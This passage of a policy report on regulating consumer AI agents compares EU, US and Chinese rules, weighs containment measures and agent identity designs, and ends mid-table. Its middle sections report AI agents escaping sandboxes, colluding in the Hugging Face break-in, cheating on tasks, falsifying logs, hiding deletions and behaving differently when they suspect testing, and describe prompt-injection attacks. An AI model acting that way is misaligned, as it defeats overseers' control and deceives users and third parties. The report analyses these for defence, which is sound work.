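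The law partly addresses the problem of shifting purposes. A business that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties, so the woman who ranks applicants with her personal agent may become responsible for meeting Article 14. But she can't change how the agent works and probably doesn't know the rule exists. A better rule would require the agent's provider to either support such uses properly or block them.

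Compensation is a separate gap. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and one of Jahangir's guests, discusses what the withdrawal left open and argues for trying again. The product liability directive doesn't fill this gap for the traveller, who has lost only money.

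### The United States between commitments and bills

The United States has no general federal law on AI agents. Companies can follow NIST's voluntary standards, and several have accepted outside auditors under the White House Accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire these auditors. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of new models before release.

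California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI. These laws cover developers of the most powerful models, not businesses such as travel agencies that deploy agents built on those models.

Members of Congress have put forward three main federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and how much the government decides, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

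- Under the revised FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would do the checking, and the government would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would also use independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even the company's own staff. Models would have to meet the government's standards.

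The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how little such a bill can have to do with consumer agents. It applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserved its heaviest duties for those with over 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI spending over three years. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The definition included some things an agent might do without meaningful human oversight, such as a cyberattack or conduct that would be theft if a person did it. But to reach the financial threshold, an agent would have to cause the loss of about 676,000 tickets at 1,480 dollars each in one incident.

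An earlier draft from June had the same focus. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft left most deployers outside its direct scope. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the July bill "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power. It adds that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, so rules for a travel agency's agent would have come from state legislatures.

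The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to people harmed by agents. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released the discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The July break-in at Hugging Face is the obvious example, because Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's test and nobody had asked the agents to attack it. If the booking agent sent a companion's passport number to the wrong website, the companion might also have a claim. The traveller probably would not, because she is the agent's user, not a third party.

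Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act also aims to make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, partly in response to attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). None of these proposals is law, and when the current Congress ends in early January, unfinished bills will lapse unless members reintroduce them.

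### Three approaches compared

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Officials follow the Opinions; companies must obey existing laws and any later rules | Developers of general-purpose models; providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Developers that state laws cover; other duties are mostly voluntary |
| What must happen before release? | Filing and testing in sensitive sectors, once regulators specify how; self-assessment for lower-risk uses | An assessment for high-risk systems, which many providers may do themselves | Voluntary federal review; the bills would add compulsory checks |
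| What can an injured person do? | Sue under existing law, since the Opinions add no remedy | Complain to a regulator; seek compensation under other laws | Sue under existing law; SAFE would add claims for third parties |
| Who enforces? | The Cyberspace Administration and sector regulators | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | State attorneys general and courts; the Commerce Department if a bill passes |

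For the Toronto booking, binding and voluntary regimes differ less than the table might suggest. The European Union has the most developed binding law, but its strictest rules don't cover agents that book travel. China has the most direct policy on which decisions an agent may take, but the policy carries no penalty. The American bills would license or test the model, but the agent's mistake may come from its tools or its provider's instructions. None of the three governments has yet made a binding general rule that an agent must ask before it spends a consumer's money.

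### Rules that arrive before the methods

A legislator can require a safety test before anyone knows how to run it. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. A company can answer such a requirement with a long report from which the regulator learns little. A small company may be unable to afford a report that its large competitors can.

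The July FRONTIER bill tried to deal with this by requiring each outside verifier to submit its own methods when it applied for a licence. The government would withdraw the licence if those methods became obsolete, or if models the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the weakness and that the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems at the companies they examine. However, the bill didn't supply the missing methods, and it required verifiers to make the difficult judgement of whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

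Legislators can also allow time for the methods to develop. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. The delay is more than twelve times as long as Muse took to reach 10 million people, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the bill's biggest problem.

Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless, needs less foresight from officials because developers would have to work out how to avoid the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a state law under which victims of catastrophic harm would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. But the rule might fail to improve safety, and Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing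 AI companies* that it could also curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The worry about open source is serious because a volunteer can't control what strangers do with her code and can't pay for the damage. Limiting the rule to large commercial developers would reduce this problem but leave some victims with nobody to sue.

For ordinary purchases, a legislator could require agents to get the user's approval of the final price and refund terms above a certain amount, unless the user had chosen otherwise. Inspectors could check compliance by using agents to buy tickets. This would require neither new methods of evaluating AI nor a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Users would still tire of approval requests, so the rule would work best if it applied to few purchases and made the provider liable when its summary of the terms was wrong.

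### Laws that nobody enforces

A strict law does little if companies expect to escape it. Suppose a provider gains $1 million a year from a practice that the law forbids, and regulators catch one offender in 50. A provider that cared only about money would stop only if the fine exceeded $50 million. Agents make detection harder because they act in private accounts, and few users will report a loss they haven't noticed.

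Supporters can reply that enforcement is a reason to combine the views. If providers had to keep records of each mandate and purchase, a regulator could look for patterns across thousands of transactions instead of waiting for complaints. Private lawsuits would help with the larger losses if legislators gave injured people a claim worth bringing.

Open-source agents are harder to regulate. A government can fine Meta or order an app store to remove a product, but there is no provider to fine when someone runs OpenClaw on her own laptop. The government could still set rules for the companies that agents deal with, such as banks and airlines. This would narrow the gap in regulation, although those companies might respond by refusing agents altogether.

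### When the state oversteps

The power to stop dangerous agents also lets a state stop useful ones. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the White House used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic then cut off all its users to avoid breaking the order. The traveller in Toronto would have been a foreign user, and if her agent had depended on either model, it could have stopped working halfway through the booking.

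American Action Forum sees this as an argument for a statute, since neither the government nor developers had clear rules to follow. Senators made a related complaint in August, when they criticised the administration for unpredictable oversight and unclear standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise both strong oversight and due process, and describe the power to halt models as targeted, for cases of serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

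Written rules make abuse easier to challenge if courts are independent and the criteria are narrow. They offer less protection where the same government writes the rules, promotes the industry and uses agents to govern. China's regulators want agents to be used for monitoring public safety and for "public opinion guidance" as well as for shopping. Under the regulators' three classes, a citizen might have the final say over her own agent but not over the agent that an official uses to assess her.

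Even a well-meaning government can reserve too many decisions for people. A user-only rule for payments would be a nuisance to the traveller, who can press a button herself, but a much greater burden to a man whose disability makes websites hard to use and who relies on an agent to pay his bills. The law already handles a similar problem through powers of attorney, which let a person delegate many decisions in advance, with formalities that protect him from doing so by accident. Regulators could likewise require a more careful grant of authority for higher-stakes payments, and keep the user-only class for the few decisions that a person may not delegate to another human either.

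## Can an agent be kept within its limits?

A law that bars agents from making some payments achieves nothing if an agent can make them anyway. Mandates, approval steps and lists of permitted websites also fail if an agent can bypass them. Most of the views above therefore assume that an agent will stay within its limits. Some researchers doubt this so strongly that they would withhold certain kinds of authority from agents altogether.

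### The argument for withholding authority

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. The table adds an example of each level from the Toronto booking.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | Summarises an airline's fare rules |
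| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends a question to the booking page or the refund page |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Chooses the fare search and fills in the dates |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Searches, compares and books |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Writes a new program for a website that its tools can't handle |

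Mitchell and colleagues then assess how raising the level affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They expect both benefits and risks to grow for five of them, including efficiency and equity, and mainly risks to grow for the other nine. Errors build up over many steps, an agent with access to more accounts can leak more from them, and actions that are harmless on their own can do damage in combination.

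They object to the top level in particular because of its security risks. At the four lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block all contact with outside parties. At the top level, the agent writes its own code and can cause breaches its developers never foresaw, because it can keep creating processes that their guardrails don't cover.

Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would offset this. Philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and reasons. Nobody has shown that AI systems have these, so philosophical accounts of agency give no separate reason to want machines to have more of it. A false alarm in 1980 also suggests that people should stay involved. US warning computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the error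 came to light only because people compared different warning systems.

Supporters of full autonomy think it could teach us about human intelligence and make up for human error. Some add that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, reliable ways to override them, and new methods of verifying that the systems can't get around their constraints. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

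The ratings are judgements drawn from research papers and product descriptions, so they indicate which dangers to expect but not how large they are. The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The booking agent falls a level short of that. A coding agent such as Claude Code writes and runs new programs all day, normally within constraints, so whether it belongs at the top level depends on whether those constraints hold. That is a question for evidence. (All four of the paper's authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.)

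### Three kinds of failure

An agent can exceed its limits in at least three ways:

- **Outsiders deceive it.** A hotel review contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it.
- **It misreads its user.** The traveller wants her money back if she cancels, and the agent buys a ticket that the airline refunds in vouchers.
- **It uses means that nobody allowed.** No fare meets her terms, so the agent claims a student discount to which she isn't entitled.

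These failures need different remedies. Even if an agent understood the traveller perfectly, it could still be deceived by the hotel review. Making it impossible for outsiders to deceive the agent might not stop it from claiming the discount.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

In most software, programmers can keep commands and data apart. When the traveller types her name into a booking form, the program passes it to the database in a slot reserved for data. The database stores whatever is in that slot and doesn't treat it as a command.

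A language model has no such slot. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words. Any part of the sequence can affect what the model writes next, including its next request to use a tool.

Developers label the different parts of the model's input and train the model to give their own instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything on a web page. This helps, but the model has only learned a tendency to follow this order from examples. The computer doesn't enforce the order, and the training may fail on text unlike those examples.

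Developers also can't tell the model to ignore every instruction it finds online. A booking site may display "Choose a fare type before you continue", and the agent has to follow that instruction to book the flight. The model must therefore judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can try to disguise a harmful instruction as one of them.

### How often attacks succeed

Security researchers call an attack indirect when the instructions are inside something the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) tests 14 models against such attacks. These attacks matter most for a booking agent, which has to read what strangers write.

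According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that its model GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. A weak attack may fail all 24 times, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer attempts.

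*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares two tests of Claude Code's automatic mode that show how much this learning matters. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. He never told the model to do anything harmful, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands might have found nothing to block.

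Both results can be correct. The firm measured resistance to a fixed set of attacks, and Rehberger looked for a weakness outside that set. His result better shows what a determined attacker could do, though his small sample is little evidence of how often ordinary users will meet such an attacker.

Public contests apply human ingenuity on a larger scale. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, pays people to attack models without telling them which model they are attacking. In a contest in spring 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, a success rate of 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that 464 people had launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models in a contest devoted to indirect prompt injection, and that at least one attack had succeeded against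 every model.

These contests show large differences between models. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and in 11.4% against the least resistant. The contests had different rules, targets and participants, so they can't show whether models are improving. A model may also withstand every attack because the test was easy. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark of office tasks is the only one it knows of with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

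An attack may also give the user no chance to refuse. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

### OpenClaw and malicious add-ons

Prompt injection has to get past the model's training, but a malicious add-on, such as the harmful OpenClaw skills Riley describes, can avoid that obstacle because the user installs it. If a skill contains ordinary harmful code, even a very careful model may not be able to block it.

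In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies describe how a bad component can reach an agent. Attackers publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. Agents are more likely to choose a tool with a persuasive description. Some tools also download more code while running, so a check at installation can miss it. Like Riley, the agencies recommend keeping an approved list, and regularly verifying the tools and versions on it.

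### Agents that cheat

A tester can easily tell whether an injected command worked, but it is harder to tell whether an agent misread its instructions or disregarded them. In the cyber agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. The agent followed its instructions literally, but any engineer would have known that the owner did not mean this.

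Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

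| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so a provider that chooses its model carefully can avoid much of this problem. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% may be a difference of only a few runs. We can't infer from these figures how often a booking agent will cheat, because the testers chose scenarios in which cheating was possible.

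Anthropic has tested whether its models would reach outside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is a big improvement over Mythos 5 in a few months, but Mythos 5.2 still sometimes reaches outside the sandbox.

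Newer models aren't always better at staying within their limits. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a simulated test in which the model had permission to attack only certain targets. GPT-6 Astra went beyond those targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts in a simulation rather than what customers could get it to do.

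Agents have also acted against their users' intentions outside tests. The independent evaluator METR lists 44 clear cases in its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and hid or misrepresented something. The catalogue can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many incidents went unreported.

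### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR has also investigated the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. To measure its models' hacking ability, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each assigned a piece of software to break into. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the outside world.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They were probably no more than a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched, which shows that a low rate of misconduct can still produce a serious incident when a company runs many agents.

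An unintended fault in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for another way to pass, and wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) notes that earlier accounts described agents hunting for answers. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined it anyway.

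The agents got into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service and were active for four and a half days. The company's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. California has since sued OpenAI, and other developers have had to reconsider their own models. UK AISI cites similar incidents in its own testing and at Anthropic and Meta. Such disclosures led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its September *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model contacts other agents without permission.

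METR's account is the best available, but it has gaps. OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of what they had done.

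That last finding is a problem for every proposal that uses logs as evidence. It supports the cyber agencies' advice to keep logs where agents can't write to them.

The incident is less informative about consumer agents because OpenAI had told the agents involved to hack something, while the traveller's agent only has to book a flight. But impossible tasks are common in everyday life too. If no refundable fare to Singapore costs less than 1,500 dollars, the agent should say so and stop. If its training rewarded finishing tasks more than honestly reporting failure, it may look for another way to finish.

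### When a model suspects a test

Most of these figures come from tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. In December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider this and still behave normally, so 96% doesn't mean that it acted differently in nearly every case. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring whether awareness of being tested changes what a model does. The company uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and has an AI judge score each test record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness appears to have shaped a definite choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that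 Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, but they could also behave worse, for example by treating a forbidden action as harmless because nothing seems real. The LessWrong post criticizes Anthropic for estimating neither the direction nor the size of this effect. The criticism is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can correct the 3.1% figure for sandbox violations. A larger test wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

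### Limits that work when the model fails

Defenders of agents can accept most of this evidence. They reply that a well-designed system should limit the damage even if the model does the wrong thing, just as a bank doesn't need to trust every cashier with the whole vault.

Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). Their main principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. They illustrate it with a company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. If the agent had been able only to draft orders, the attacker could not have changed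 contracts or approved payments through it.

The agencies also recommend separating reading from acting. For the Toronto booking, one agent could read travel sites without access to the traveller's card or passwords. It would return only a price, the dates and a refund type from a fixed list. A second agent would have access to payment but would never see the web pages. A hidden instruction in a hotel review could still make the first agent report a false price, but the instruction itself couldn't reach the second agent in those fields. It could if the first agent were allowed to return free text.

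Spending caps reduce the loss from an attack without making it less likely. If the agent fails 2.87% of the time, as in OpenAI's test, and a successful attacker spends everything the card allows, the average loss per attempted attack is 574 dollars with a limit of 20,000 dollars and 43 dollars with a limit of 1,500 dollars. To achieve the same reduction by improving the model alone, OpenAI would have to cut the failure rate to about 0.2%.

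Being able to undo an agent's actions helps when mistakes get past other safeguards. The agencies want operators to be able to restore a system to an earlier version that worked, and to require a person's approval before an agent does something costly or hard to undo. The operator must decide which actions need approval, because an agent could decide that none of its own do.

Not every safeguard that companies call a limit works independently of the model.

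| Limit | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A standing instruction never to buy non-refundable fares | The agent's model | The model misreads or disregards it |
| Training to rank the user's request above web content | The agent's model | A new kind of attack gets past the training |
| Automatic review of each action by a second model | Another model | The reviewer misses it, as Claude Code's did with 11% of dangerous commands |
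| A login that can only read | The airline's computer | The agent passes on what it has read |
| A spending cap | The card issuer | The agent makes a bad purchase below the cap |
| A list of permitted websites | Network software | A permitted site contains a hidden instruction |
| A sandbox | The computer that runs the agent | The sandbox has a flaw |
| A right to cancel | The airline | Cancelling doesn't take back a passport number |

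Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* offers some evidence that outside enforcement works. He told five leading models to cheat and then applied one fixed policy to their requests for tools. Successful cheating fell by roughly 79%, but about a fifth of it remained, so a single policy isn't enough. Dang works for a security company and the experiment was small, but a reduction is plausible.

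Companies therefore combine several layers of protection. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each of the company's consumer agents has its own computer and works only with apps the user connects. Users can add rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes training, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring for its most advanced models.

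Layers of protection multiply each other's effect only if they fail for different reasons. If an attack gets past the model one time in 35 and past an independent check one time in nine, it gets past both about one time in 315. But if the check is also a language model with similar training, text that gets past one may well get past the other, and the real figure could be much closer to one in 35. A spending cap is a better second layer in this respect, because the wording of an attack has no effect on it.

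### How much authority to withhold

The break-in at Hugging Face weakens but doesn't refute the defenders' reply. OpenAI had relied on isolation, a limit outside the model, and the isolation failed. Sandboxes and networks are software too, and the latest models are good at finding flaws in software. A limit that would hold for a booking agent may not hold for a model that can spend days looking for a way around it.

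The cyber agencies also recommend more than technical limits. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad access. They even suggest asking whether a repetitive process should be simplified or dropped rather than automated. Until methods of testing and securing agents mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

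In practice this is close to what Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but the agencies base their limits on what could go wrong in the task, while Mitchell and colleagues base theirs on what the agent can do. The task is usually the better guide. A simple program that can launch a missile is more dangerous than an agent that writes its own code in an empty sandbox. But ability matters when the agent could use it to extend its own reach, as OpenAI's agents did, because the task then no longer determines how much damage the agent can do.

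A provider could therefore let an ordinary agent spend small, recoverable sums under a cap that the bank enforces, but refuse to connect a model with strong hacking skills to the same account. By the agencies' standard, the Toronto booking would still be borderline. The sum is modest, but a passport number is sensitive, and the traveller can't get it back if the agent sends it to the wrong site. She could let the agent find the fare, then enter the passport number herself.

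## Who should be able to learn whose agent it is?

Suppose the Toronto traveller's agent sends her companion's passport number to the wrong website, and somebody uses it for fraud. The companion never chose the agent, and he needs someone to hold responsible. A rule that every agent must name its owner would give him a name, but it would also identify the owners of agents that never harm anyone. The traveller's agent might query twenty sites to find one fare. With her name, each site could keep a history of her travel plans, sell that history or quote her a higher price, and a government could demand the records.

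Binding an agent means verifying which person or company is accountable for it, and disclosure means revealing who that is. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can bind an agent to a verified person without disclosing who that person is to any business the agent deals with. They designed and operate a national system in China that is meant to do this. Their paper is therefore unusually detailed, but they have a stake in the system, and the lead author's company owns part of the venture that runs it.

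### Three designs

Under **visible identity**, the agent's provider verifies the owner, and the agent identifies her to every platform or counterparty that asks. If something goes wrong, the platform looks up her name in its log. Companies that sell identity systems for agents mostly take this approach and treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement.

With **selective disclosure**, the owner holds her own credentials and decides what to show. The European Union's digital identity wallet works this way for people and businesses. A government issues a signed credential, a website asks for certain facts, and the user reveals only those she agrees to share, such as that she is over 18. The website then checks the signature.

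The wallet has no means of binding an agent to its owner, so the Union would have to add one. He and colleagues also point out that a user can decline to disclose anything, that an agent making thousands of decisions can't stop to ask her about each, and that a court has no built-in way to identify an owner who won't cooperate. Standing rules could deal with the thousands of decisions. For example, the traveller could have her agent share her name with airlines but nothing with fare sites. A website can refuse to sell to an agent that discloses too little, though that doesn't help a victim who never dealt with the agent.

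The wallet could also allow the issuer of a credential to track its use. European law bars this without the user's permission, but in the current technical formats the issuer's signature is the same every time the user shows the credential. An issuer that obtained a website's records could recognise the signature and work out who had visited.

In an **escrow** system, a trusted body records who owns the agent and keeps the name secret. The agent shows websites proof that it has a verified owner, and the websites keep a record of that proof. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the trusted body to release the name.

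### China's two-agency system

China's version of escrow splits the link between an agent and its owner into two halves, connected by a reference number that only two agencies have.

| Body | What it holds | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police | The reference number and the owner's true identity | Which agents she owns |
| State Information Center, a public institution under the economic planning agency | The reference number, a digital identifier for the owner, and each agent's public key and name | Who the owner is |
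| China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain | Each agent's name, public key and current network address | Either half of the link |

To bind an agent, its owner goes through four steps:

1. She opens the State Information Center's app, which redirects her to the police ministry's identity service. The service verifies her identity, partly with a face scan. She does this once, however many agents she later registers.
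2. The ministry sends the Center the reference number and confirms that she is a real person, without giving her name. Other services that use the ministry's system receive different numbers for her, so they can't use the number to match their records with the Center's.
3. She installs the Center's connector on her own computer, phone or cloud account. The agent has a pair of keys, and the Center registers the public one.
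4. The Center issues a credential showing that the agent has a verified owner. It contains neither her name nor the reference number. The agent also gets a public name that looks like an email address.

When the owner is a company, a national register of organisations does the ministry's part of the job.

The system makes a record each time the agent sends a request to a service that requires accountability. The connector generates a fresh proof from the credential, and the service checks and keeps it. Other services can accept requests without proof, so a fare search might leave no record while a purchase leaves one. Agents can also sign individual messages, though He and colleagues haven't settled whether agents will do so routinely. More frequent records make it easier to prove what an agent did, but they leave a longer trail of its owner's activity.

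If a registered agent defrauds a shop, the shop gives the authorities its record, which identifies the agent. A legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number for that agent, then orders the police ministry to match the number to a person. Only the legal authority sees both pieces of information. A hacker who broke into one agency would get either agents or names, but not the link between them.

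### What the two agencies can't prevent

He and colleagues say that a state able to compel both agencies can identify any registered owner, and that Chinese authorities can lawfully do so. Only rules and institutions keep the agencies separate, so no technical control would stop an improper order. The system doesn't notify the owner when a trace happens. Each agency may log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace, because an auditor who did so would also learn who owned the agent.

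Even without owners' names, the State Information Center can group all of one person's agents into a profile, and it can cut them all off together when an authorised government body formally requests it. Which bodies are authorised and how an owner could appeal are still undecided. Businesses can also build profiles, because an agent's public name is the same everywhere. If several businesses pooled their records, they could identify a family from the agent that booked its medical appointments, without help from the police.

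Threshold escrow, a cryptographic method, could provide a stronger barrier. Several bodies hold parts of a key, and a minimum number must cooperate to reveal a name. If the minimum is three of five, two holders can't carry out an improper trace by themselves, but a proper trace fails if three holders are unavailable. He and colleagues concede that this resists abuse better than their own system. They chose to split the system between agencies because the ministry's identity service already worked that way, and they note that a state would probably appoint all the key holders.

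They suggest choosing a design by asking whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to an agent's owner. Escrow makes sense if companies are the greater threat and courts can restrain the authorities. If courts can't, they advise "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to judge whether China meets the condition. This omits the most important judgement, although the system's own operators would not be the best people to make it.

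### Whether the system has launched

In July 2026, the system was in internal testing, and its operators planned to open it to the public in the third quarter. Whether they did is unconfirmed. Chinese media reported on several other identity systems for agents around that time, which are easy to confuse with it:

- In July, officials issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes under a new set of national standards, according to 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).
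- On 18 September, a government research academy began a trial of its own identity network in Xiamen, having started in Beijing (新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026)). By 9 October it was accepting applications from companies and developers, as 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports.
- In October, the China Internet Network Information Center and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform that ties an agent's identity to a domain name, described in IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). The Center also assigns names in the two-agency system, which adds to the confusion.

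Registration in the two-agency system is voluntary under present law. In November, eleven government bodies also made registration voluntary in their rules on digital identities that work across platforms. The rules, in 中国网's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026), have the police ministry verify individuals and encourage the use of these identities for agents. But if most shops and banks demanded registration, people who wanted a useful agent would have little choice but to register, and those whom the face scan failed to recognise would be shut out.

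### What each party would learn about the flight

The table assumes that Canada adopted each design, and that the agent searched twenty fare sites before buying from one airline.

| Design | Fare sites | Airline | Agent's provider | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
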